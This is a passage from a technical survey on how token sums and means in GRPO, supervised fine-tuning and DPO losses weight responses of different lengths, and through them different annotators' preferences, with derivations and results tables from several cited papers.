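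A method's name is also a poor guide to its reduction, so anyone comparing published results has to check the formula. Liu and colleagues write the objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, as a plain sum over tokens. But they examined several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided by response length, and had done so before GRPO appeared. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pre-training, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name GRPO for a version with a token-mean.

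### Why a sum over tokens does not overcount long responses

Under a token-mean, response D gets half of the total weight in the example, and A gets about 6 percent. Token-level losses therefore seem to give long responses too much influence. *λ-GRPO* argues that because the same advantage applies to every token, longer responses "contribute disproportionately to gradient updates".

Whether that is too much depends on the estimand, which here is the gradient of the average reward. For one prompt $x$, the average reward is the sum over all possible responses of each one's probability times its reward:

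$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Since the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

This last form is an average over responses that the model writes itself, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, which gives

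$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Subtracting a fixed number $b$ from the reward changes nothing on average. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$ is zero. This is why GRPO can use the advantage in place of the raw reward. (The group's average includes the response itself, which only shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$.) The estimate from a group is then

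$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

Each response has a weight of $1/G$, and so does each of its tokens. The gradients of the token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the response's log-probability. Doubling the probability of a 300-token response takes an increase of only about 0.2 percent in each token's probability, because the response's probability is the product of them. Dividing the sum by 300 reduces the weight of the whole response to 1/300 of what it was, rather than correcting a double count.

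The sequence-mean weights all responses equally only if the quantity being averaged is each response's mean token loss. The estimand uses each response's whole log-probability, and by that measure the sequence-mean gives response A eight times the weight of response D. Dr. GRPO matches the estimand up to a constant, and so does DAPO, except that its divisor varies.

This result is exact only for the first update after the model generates its responses. Developers often take several updates on the same batch, and clipping then removes some tokens from the gradient under any of the three rules.

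### What dividing by length favors

The same algebra reveals which objective the sequence-mean pursues. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its expected gradient is proportional to that of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y) - b}{T}\right],$$

where $b$ is the current average reward, held fixed during the update. A correct response has a positive numerator, so it scores higher when it is short. An incorrect response has a negative numerator, so it scores higher, meaning closer to zero, when it is long. Liu and colleagues identified both effects. They argued that the steadily longer responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning, might partly come from this bias. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO kept incorrect responses from growing longer and longer.

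Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers equally often: brief answers of 100 tokens that are right 80 percent of the time, detailed answers of 300 tokens that are right 90 percent of the time, and 100-token guesses that are always wrong. The average reward is about 0.57. The average advantage is 0.23 for brief answers and 0.33 for detailed ones, so the true gradient favors detailed answers. Dividing by length gives brief answers more than twice the credit of detailed ones (0.0023 against 0.0011), so their probability grows faster even though they are less accurate.

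The distortion in this example is temporary. As the model stops guessing, the average reward rises above 0.8, so brief answers score below average and training starts to replace them with detailed ones. The sequence-mean affects the course of training here more than the end result, but real training runs stop after a limited number of steps and may end before the distortion is corrected.

The strength of the effect varies by method and task. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within a step, but finds it more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It also links the direction of the effect to accuracy, with responses getting shorter when most are correct and longer when most are wrong. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?*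 (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it learned from incorrect responses as well as correct ones.

Length can also be part of what the user asked for. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to images crowded with objects, where listing more objects takes more tokens. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have positive advantages, so the sequence-mean pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. *Falcon Perception-HD* therefore switched to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet trained a model whose first token selects quick, short or long reasoning. Under a sequence-mean, that token would get a tenth as much weight in a 10,000-token response as in a 1,000-token one. They chose a token-mean to avoid weakening the mode meant for the hardest problems.

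### The price of the correct target

One disadvantage of long responses is that their gradients are noisier, because each token adds some randomness. He et al. had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write 128 responses to one math question and found that the squared deviation from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to length. If this holds generally, the typical deviation grows with the square root of length, so a response with nine times the tokens is about three times as noisy.

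Dividing by length reduces this noise. Under He and colleagues' assumptions, a sequence-mean never has a higher noise-to-signal ratio than a token-mean or a constant divisor. For the group of four responses above, its ratio is 24 percent lower. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance.

Their experiments suggest that the noise can matter more than the bias. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on math and on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, changing only the reduction. On CountDown, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 percent with the sequence-mean, 80.0 with the token-mean and 78.1 with the constant divisor. On math, the three rules scored within one percentage point of each other for both models. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems,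 which inflates the results of every method, especially the unstable ones.

He and colleagues designed VL Norm to have both advantages. It weights responses by $1/T_i$ and then rescales the weights so that they always add up to the same total. It scored best in most settings, including 84.7 percent on CountDown with the smaller model. They call it unbiased, but the proof assumes that every response's gradient has the same expected value whatever its length, or, in survey statistics terms, that length is uninformative. If that were true, GRPO's division by length would also change only the size of the gradient, not its direction. The assumption is false when incorrect responses tend to be longer. Within a group, VL Norm in its lowest-variance form has exactly the same relative weights as GRPO, so it also favors short correct and long incorrect responses.

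Their other complaint about GRPO, that its updates shrink as responses get longer, also matters less with AdamW, which compensates for gradual changes in gradient size.

### Sign-length coupling and Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues object to the token-mean for a different reason. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each incorrect one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying by the number of responses gives both sides the same total, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. But a token-mean also multiplies each side by its average length:

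$$\text{objective} \;\propto\; \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{\sum_j T_j}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right).$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are averages of the clipped probability ratios over their tokens. In the example, the average lengths are 200 and 600, so incorrect responses have three times the weight of correct ones. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. The sequence-mean avoids it, but they accept that it gives too little weight to tokens in long responses.

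Their fix, Balanced Aggregation, takes a token-mean over the correct responses and another over the incorrect ones, then combines the two in proportion to the number of responses in each:

$$\frac{k}{G}\,\big(\text{token-mean over correct}\big) + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\big(\text{token-mean over incorrect}\big).$$

Each token then has a weight of $1/(G\bar T_+)$ in a correct response and $1/(G\bar T_-)$ in an incorrect one. In the example, these weights are $12.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$. This is GRPO's formula with each response's length replaced by the average length of the correct responses if it is correct, or of the incorrect responses if it is not.

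The policy gradient doesn't support calling sign-length coupling a bias. The probabilities of a correct and an incorrect response add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla P(\text{correct}) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{incorrect}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

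where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for responses of the named kind and 0 for the rest. On average, then, raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of incorrect ones are the same change to the model. Tripling the weight on one side makes the step larger without changing its direction. The unequal totals under a token-mean are just what remains when every response keeps its full log-probability.

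By the same argument, Balanced Aggregation is nearly unbiased, since it multiplies each side by a constant. The exception is small samples, where the average length depends on the responses it weights. If only one response out of 16 is correct, $\bar T_+$ is that response's own length, and Balanced Aggregation treats it exactly as GRPO does. When rewards are 0 or 1, only the sequence-mean changes the estimand, because only it gives different weights to responses with the same reward.

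Huang and colleagues support their criticism with training curves in which the token-mean loss drifts well above zero, while the losses under the other two rules stay close to it. But the formula produces this gap even before training begins. In the example, all the probability ratios start at 1, so the token-mean loss starts at 0.5 and the other two at 0. Fontana and colleagues warn that the loss value is not a reliable sign of progress in methods of this kind, so the drift doesn't prove that the gradient points the wrong way.

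Balanced Aggregation could still help by reducing noise, since it lowers the weight of incorrect responses when they are long. *ARLArena* provides related evidence, tracing the collapse of several training runs largely to responses with negative advantages that the model had already made much less likely. Removing these responses raised one method's success rate on a household task from 25 to 77 percent. That method used unusually loose clipping, so the result may not carry over.

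Huang and colleagues tested the three reductions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained each model on two sets of math problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt, and kept everything else the same. The table shows averages over five math benchmarks and one coding benchmark, in percent, with the best result in bold. Accuracy is the average over eight attempts at each problem, and best of 8 is the share of problems solved in at least one of those attempts.

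| Training data and model | Reduction | Peak accuracy | Peak best of 8 | Final accuracy | Final best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence-mean | 35.78 | 48.21 | **34.46** | 45.98 |
| | Token-mean | 35.95 | 48.69 | 33.64 | 44.34 |
| | Balanced | **36.34** | **48.96** | 34.24 | **46.27** |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence-mean | **49.47** | 59.90 | 44.81 | 55.22 |
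| | Token-mean | 48.76 | 60.58 | 43.60 | 56.08 |
| | Balanced | 49.28 | **60.86** | **46.95** | **58.61** |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence-mean | 34.05 | 46.97 | 31.72 | 43.60 |
| | Token-mean | **35.39** | **47.68** | 32.92 | **45.27** |
| | Balanced | 34.23 | 47.50 | **33.19** | 44.43 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence-mean | 48.12 | 59.50 | 46.14 | **57.30** |
| | Token-mean | 48.42 | 60.53 | 43.49 | 55.57 |
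| | Balanced | **48.79** | **60.94** | **46.40** | 55.50 |

Balanced Aggregation does best in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worst in the last cell of the table. The other two rules do best in three each. Many of the margins are under one point, and the table has no error bars. Balanced Aggregation's clearest advantage is in final accuracy, where it beats the token-mean in all four settings, by up to 3.4 points.

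The paper also concludes that the token-mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths vary widely, while the sequence-mean suits Qwen3-1.7B, which has a larger gap in length between correct and incorrect responses. The first claim has fair support, since the token-mean is ahead of the sequence-mean in six of eight comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B, each rule is ahead in four.

### No reduction wins everywhere

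Other controlled comparisons are also mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared sequence-level and token-level losses on two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, one only pre-trained and the other aligned, meaning it had already learned to follow instructions and reason. The pre-trained version consistently learned faster and reached higher peak accuracy with the token-level loss, especially on hard problems. The aligned version did better with the sequence-level loss on most datasets.

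They suggest that aligned models already reason stably, so equal token weights are unnecessary or even harmful. A trade-off between bias and noise could produce the same pattern. A model that still has a lot to learn gets a strong signal and can tolerate a noisier gradient, whereas a model near its performance limit may benefit more from a less noisy one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

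*ARLArena* tested agents, meaning models that act over many steps. Replacing the token-mean with a sequence-mean lowered the average score across four tasks from 46.2 to 39.2. Accuracy on one set of competition math problems fell from 50.0 to 27.6 percent, but success on the household task rose from 62 to 73 percent. The math responses varied most in length, and the two rules differ most when lengths vary. The paper's conclusion describes the choice of rule as having a limited effect, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

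*λ-GRPO* learns the length weights during training. It standardizes the lengths within each group, converts them to numbers close to 1, raises these to a power $\lambda$ and rescales the results so that they add up to $G$. When $\lambda$ is 0, all tokens count equally, as in DAPO. Positive values give more weight to longer responses, and negative values give more weight to shorter ones. Training starts with $\lambda$ at 0 and adjusts it along with the model's parameters.

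Averaged over eight math benchmarks, this method scored 37.8, 43.8 and 53.5 percent with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The token-mean scored 36.5, 42.6 and 51.9 percent, and the sequence-mean 35.9, 42.8 and 51.8, so the two fixed rules never differed by more than 0.6 points. The gains from the learned weights were uneven, and the sequence-mean beat them on the AIME competition problems at all three sizes. For the 3-billion model, response lengths under all three methods settled within a few dozen tokens of each other, so the choice of reduction mattered little there.

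Learning $\lambda$ this way is a problem because updates to $\lambda$ increase the training objective by shifting weight toward whichever response lengths have high advantages in the current batch. If incorrect responses are longer, $\lambda$ should fall below zero, which moves the weights back toward GRPO's. This shift raises the objective even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Openings that all responses share

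Unequal weights also affect the start of a response. Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words, and the model's token probabilities are identical for as long as the text is. Fontana and colleagues prove that the gradient on this shared opening is proportional to $\sum_i \omega_i A_i$, where the sum runs over the responses that share it and $\omega_i$ is the weight on a token of response $i$, including its probability ratio.

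If all the responses in a group share an opening, their advantages add up to zero, so equal token weights leave no gradient on it. This is appropriate because a shared opening can't account for why some responses succeeded and others failed. Under a sequence-mean, the terms no longer cancel. Suppose responses A to D start with the same ten tokens and have advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The weighted sum for each shared token is $25 + 8.3 - 6.25 - 3.1$, or about 24 ten-thousandths. Training therefore makes the opening more likely, with almost as much weight per token as it gives the rest of A, the shortest correct response. If the correct responses had been the longer ones, training would have made the same opening less likely.

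Balanced Aggregation doesn't fully solve this. It leaves a net push of about 0.0017 in the same example because it weights tokens in correct and incorrect responses differently. Only equal token weights cancel in every such group, whichever responses are correct. When only some responses share an opening, equal weights leave a useful gradient that reflects how those responses did compared with the group.

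Early tokens affect everything that follows, so a model could pick up a habitual tone or format this way. Fontana and colleagues note that developers might use the effect to control verbosity. They prove a result about the gradient but don't measure how much the effect changes a trained model's style.

### From length to people

All these experiments used a program to score responses, so they provide evidence about length, accuracy and stability, but not about whose preferences a model follows. In RLHF, the reduction is applied after the reward model has scored the responses, so it can favor some people's taste over others' only if the responses the two groups like differ systematically in length.

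That condition is plausible. *λ-GRPO* cites earlier findings that much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer responses rather than better ones, and that reward models and preference datasets often favor length. These findings concern the average judgment, however, and the reduction can favor one group of people over another only if annotators also disagree about length.

Suppose the percentages in the earlier example measure approval instead of accuracy. Eighty percent of people approve of the brief habit, 90 percent approve of the detailed one, and nobody approves of the third. At least 10 percent of people then approve of detailed answers but not brief ones. With a sequence-mean, the brief habit still spreads faster at first, which disadvantages those people. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can stop training before the detailed habit catches up, so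 the tilt toward brief answers may last.

A sequence-mean doesn't always favor people who like brevity, because its effect depends on how good the responses are as well as on who prefers what. It reduces the penalty on long responses that score below average, so a model whose responses annotators mostly dislike could become wordier.

The defense of Balanced Aggregation also weakens when people's preferences replace a checker, because it relied on rewards having only two values and a reward model gives graded scores. Huang and colleagues extend their method to graded rewards by giving the responses above the average and those below it the same total weight. If the responses below average are longer, each of their tokens counts less. Training then penalizes a response one point below average less than it rewards a response one point above, so it can favor a habit with erratic results over one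 that is reliably good. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor avoids this because it weights a point of reward equally on either side of the average.

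## Token sums and means in supervised fine-tuning and DPO

In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model learns from existing responses instead of generating new ones during training. Each response is tied to somebody's choice, so weighting responses by length can directly give some people's choices more weight than others'.

### Fine-tuning on preferred answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, such as the ones annotators preferred. The loss on each token is the negative log of the probability the model gave it. Suppose half of the annotators like detail and supply 900-token answers, and the other half like brevity and supply 100-token answers. Under a token-mean, the annotators who like detail account for 90 percent of the loss terms. A sequence-mean gives each half equal weight, which looks fairer.

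The trained model doesn't behave that way. Users notice how often it writes each kind of answer, and it commits to one kind at the first token where the two differ. Let $p$ be the probability that it starts the long answer. Each long example contributes one term, $\log p$, that bears on this choice, and each short example contributes $\log(1-p)$. The hundreds of other terms only teach the model how to continue an answer it has already started. A token-mean gives the two terms equal weight, and their sum is highest at $p = 1/2$. A sequence-mean gives them weights of 1/900 and 1/100, so the best value is

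$$p = \frac{1/900}{1/900 + 1/100} = 0.1.$$

Half of the annotators wanted long answers, but the model writes them only a tenth of the time.

The token sum weights responses correctly because it is maximum likelihood for whole responses. As in reinforcement learning, the token terms add up to each response's full log-probability, so the sum counts each response once, however long it is. Dividing the sum by the fixed number of tokens in the dataset does not change this weighting.

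The same sum links fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small math model, shows that the reinforcement learning update points in the same direction as token-sum fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers when correct answers earn 1, incorrect ones earn 0 and nothing is subtracted from the reward.

The long answers' 90 percent share of the tokens matters when the model can't distinguish long answers from short ones. Suppose technical terms make up 20 percent of the long answers and 10 percent of the short ones, and a very simple model has to use one rate for both. A token-mean sets the rate at 19 percent and a sequence-mean at 15 percent. A large language model's predictions depend on the prompt and the preceding text, so it seldom has to use a single rate, but a model with limited capacity will fit the long answers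 more closely under a token-mean.

Computing the token-mean separately for each minibatch brings back the ratio bias, because it divides by the batch's token count, which varies between batches. If each batch has one response, the token-mean equals the sequence-mean, and $p$ falls to 0.1 again. Assuming plain gradient steps, $p$ settles at about 0.21 with two randomly drawn responses per batch and about 0.49 with 32. Dividing every batch by the same constant brings $p$ back to one half.

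### The summed and the averaged margin

DPO compares two responses, so it needs a reward for each. Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio at token $t$, meaning the logarithm of the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Standard DPO adds these up over the $T$ tokens of a response, while length-normalized DPO averages them:

$$\hat r_{\text{sum}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t, \qquad \hat r_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t.$$

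The margin $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. The chain rule shows where the extra factor in DPO's gradient comes from. The derivative of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. For the summed form, this gives

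$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \nabla \log \pi(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \nabla \log \pi(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right].$$

Length therefore affects a pair's gradient through the margin, which determines the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and through the number of terms in each sum.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 0.02 on every token of the chosen answer and zero on the rejected one. If the chosen answer has 500 tokens, the margin is 1.0 and the factor is 0.27. If it has 100 tokens, the margin is 0.2 and the factor is 0.45. The factor alone gives the short answer more weight, but the long one contributes five times as many token gradients. The table shows the factor multiplied by the number of chosen tokens at different stages of training.

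| Log-ratio per token | Factor, 500 tokens | Factor, 100 tokens | Factor × tokens, 500 | Factor × tokens, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 250 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 134 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 3 | 27 |

The long answer's total starts at five times the short answer's and is still three times as large at a log-ratio of 0.02. The totals are equal at about 0.05, and beyond that the short answer's is larger. These totals assume that the token gradients all point the same way. If the gradients were unrelated, their combined size would grow only with the square root of length, and the long answer's total at 0.02 would be about 1.3 times the short answer's instead of three times.

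The summed form learns long answers first but doesn't permanently favor them. At a log-ratio of 0.02, the model assigns a probability of 73 percent to the choice of the long answer and 55 percent to the choice of the short one. Developers often stop after one pass through the data, so annotators who choose long answers can end up better represented because training ended before reaching the later rows of the table.

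This also complicates a common explanation of why DPO makes models wordy. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that a long chosen response gets an overestimated reward and therefore contributes more to the gradient. But their formula contains the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as the reward margin grows. The long response can contribute more only because it has more token gradients, and only until the shrinking factor outweighs that increase.

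Averaging removes both effects. With a normalized $\beta$ of 5, the margin in the example is 0.1 and the factor is 0.475 at either length, and each response's token weights add up to the same total. But averaging also changes the objective. For two responses of equal length $T$, normalized DPO is identical to summed DPO with $\beta$ divided by $T$, so a normalized $\beta$ of 5 corresponds to a summed $\beta$ of 0.05 for 100-token answers and 0.01 for 500-token answers. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the trained model can move further from it on long answers than on short ones for the same strength of preference.

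### What the corrections of 2024 did

Researchers proposed several length corrections in 2024, and tested them on models that are now old. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. Their reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and the chosen response has to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\ell^{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T^+}\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T^-}\log\pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

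They trained two versions of the open model Mistral 7B, one with the division by length and one without. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate statistically corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Base model: win rate | Base model: length | Instruct model: win rate | Instruct model: length |
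|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 1,477 | 26.8% | 1,808 |
| SimPO without normalization | 11.9% | 2,345 | 19.1% | 2,067 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 32.1% | 2,193 |

Normalization nearly doubled the base model's win rate and shortened its answers by 20 percent. It also improved the instruct model's win rate but made its answers 6 percent longer. With both models, SimPO's answers were more than 20 percent longer than those of summed DPO, so averaging over tokens doesn't guarantee short answers.

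The middle row is a poor guide to summed DPO because its loss has no reference model. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Multiplying the summed log-probabilities by $\beta$ gives a 500-token answer a score of −50 and a 100-token answer a score of −10. If the annotator chose the long answer, the margin is −40 and the gradient factor is close to 1. If the annotator chose the short one, the margin is +40 and the factor is practically zero, so that choice barely affects training. Meng and colleagues found that the unnormalized model learned poorly from pairs with a shorter winner. In DPO, the trained model starts equal to the reference, so every margin starts at zero whatever the lengths. The correlation between response length and average log-probability reflects this difference. It is 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

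Lu and colleagues tested sums against means more directly by keeping DPO's reference model. One of their variants averages the log-ratios in each response and multiplies both averages by the mean length of the pair. This removes the effect of length differences within a pair, but a pair of long responses still has a larger margin than a pair of short ones. Their preferred method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the worked example, if the rejected answer has 100 tokens, SamPO draws 100 of the chosen answer's 500 and gets a margin of 0.2 instead of 1.0.

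They trained Tulu2-13B, an open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and the win rate is the length-controlled one from AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| DPO (sum) | 372 | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| DPO (rescaled mean) | 283 | 52.4% | 14.5% |
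| SamPO | 339 | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| SimPO | 336 | 50.5% | 7.8% |

Averaging removed 89 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, but lowered each measure of quality by about half a point. SamPO gave better answers but removed only 33. Lu and colleagues argue that SamPO does better because random sampling preserves the variation between tokens, which averaging erases. But the two methods also scale the margin differently, so sampling may not be the reason for the improvement. On average, SamPO's margin is the difference in mean log-ratios times the shorter length, whereas the averaging variant multiplies that difference by the mean length. In a separate test with a 72-billion-parameter model, a team of 30 annotators found 78 percent of answers acceptable after SamPO and 72 percent after DPO.

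SimPO's results varied widely in these experiments. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate to 31 percent, compared with 23 percent for DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, its answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. One was just "Sure!", where the preferred response offered the user some links. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, SimPO's answers still beat those of the starting model 79 percent of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, where omissions are easier to notice, SimPO won only 33 percent of comparisons, while DPO won 61 percent.

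### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Length normalization has since become common. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts preference training to math, describes SimPO as one of the most popular methods. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, use length-normalized DPO throughout, citing a comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues that found it better than the summed form. They don't retest that finding, and they measure success by whether the chosen response has the higher average log-probability, which is itself normalized by length.

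Prignano and colleagues also normalize by length, with a $\beta$ of 5 and one pass over the data. They argue that a summed margin partly reflects length rather than quality, and that averaging removes this bias. Yet their results suggest that solutions still got longer. When the model had room for about 128,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised accuracy on all seven math benchmarks, by 4 to 9 points. With half as much room, it lowered accuracy on four of the seven. The natural explanation is that more solutions ran out of space, although the two evaluations also differed in some technical settings. The chosen solutions in the training data came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. If the larger model reasoned at greater length, normalized DPO could have trained the model to do the same.

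Prignano and colleagues chose a token-mean for reinforcement learning on the same model. They write that both ways of normalizing introduce biases related to length.

### Whose preference for length is it?

Annotators may prefer longer answers, so a wordy model doesn't prove that the loss is at fault. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses were on average 5 percent longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8 percent longer in the Reddit summaries. But models trained on these data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as the ones in the data.

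The token sum doesn't fully explain this. Even a correctly estimated preference produces a large change in behavior when $\beta$ is small, and Park and colleagues found that answers got longer as they lowered $\beta$. They also found that the reward implied by the trained model had little or no relationship with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on answers the model had written itself. They conclude that DPO exploits errors in the reward outside the range of the training data. However, some of the relationship with length is arithmetic. A model gives its own answers a higher probability, on average, than the reference model does, so the log-ratios in them tend to be positive and add up to larger sums in longer answers.

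Changing the loss while keeping the data fixed gives better evidence that the loss itself has an effect. Lu and colleagues did this with two subsets of UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. Under DPO, average accuracy was 51 percent after training on longer winners but only 41 percent after training on shorter ones. Under SamPO, the figures were 51 and 50 percent. Both losses used the same data, so the drop under DPO must come from the loss. One likely reason is that when the winner is shorter, most of the token gradients come from the rejected response, so training mainly lowers probabilities and has fewer tokens from which to learn what to write instead. A developer who used summed DPO on the judgments of people who like short answers would therefore risk giving those people a model that is worse overall, not just wordier.

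Removing the effect of length can also go too far. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the objective, which in DPO adds $\alpha(T^+ - T^-)$ to the margin. This lowers the gradient factor for pairs with a longer winner and raises it for pairs with a shorter one. With GPT-4 as the judge and answer lengths matched, the penalized models won close to 20 percent more often on dialogue and close to 15 percent more often on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a method separating the preference for verbosity from other preferences shortened answers by 10 to 40 percent and improved performance.

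But suppose two equally large groups judge the same pair of answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 100, and each group picks a different one. Let $\Delta$ be the margin of the long answer over the short one. Standard DPO fits the vote shares, so an even split puts $\Delta$ at zero and leaves the relative odds of the two answers as they were in the reference model. With the length penalty, the loss contains $\Delta + 400\alpha$ in place of $\Delta$, and the minimum moves to $\Delta = -400\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the value Park and colleagues used for much shorter dialogue answers, the margin is −4, which would all but eliminate the long answer if $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller penalty would have a milder effect, but it would still favor the people who like brevity even though the votes were tied.

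## How prompts gain or lose weight

A prompt with many comparisons can outweigh a prompt with few, just as a long response can outweigh a short one. Reinforcement learning removes that imbalance by drawing the same number of responses for every prompt, but the spread of the rewards then affects how much each prompt counts.

### Ranked lists

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of models that followed instructions better than GPT-3. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. If every comparison had the same weight, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

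To prevent this, Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Written out over $N$ prompts, where prompt $x$ has $K_x$ responses, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{\binom{K_x}{2}} \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Each prompt now has a weight of $1/N$. A single comparison carries $1/6$ of its prompt's weight in a list of four responses and $1/36$ in a list of nine.

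The comparisons within a list also caused overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A response in a list of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model could adjust to it in eight updates. Putting all of a prompt's comparisons into the same batch solved the problem. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each response only once. Batching by prompt doesn't by itself give prompts equal weight, since a developer could still weight every comparison equally. But each batch held 64 prompts, so dividing the loss by the number of prompts keeps the divisor fixed and avoids ratio bias, which arises when the divisor varies between batches.

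Equal prompt weights also make statistical sense when the comparisons in a list are strongly correlated. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information. The precision formula for clusters gives a list of nine responses twice the weight of a list of four if the correlation between comparisons is 0.1, but only 1.1 times the weight if it is 0.5.

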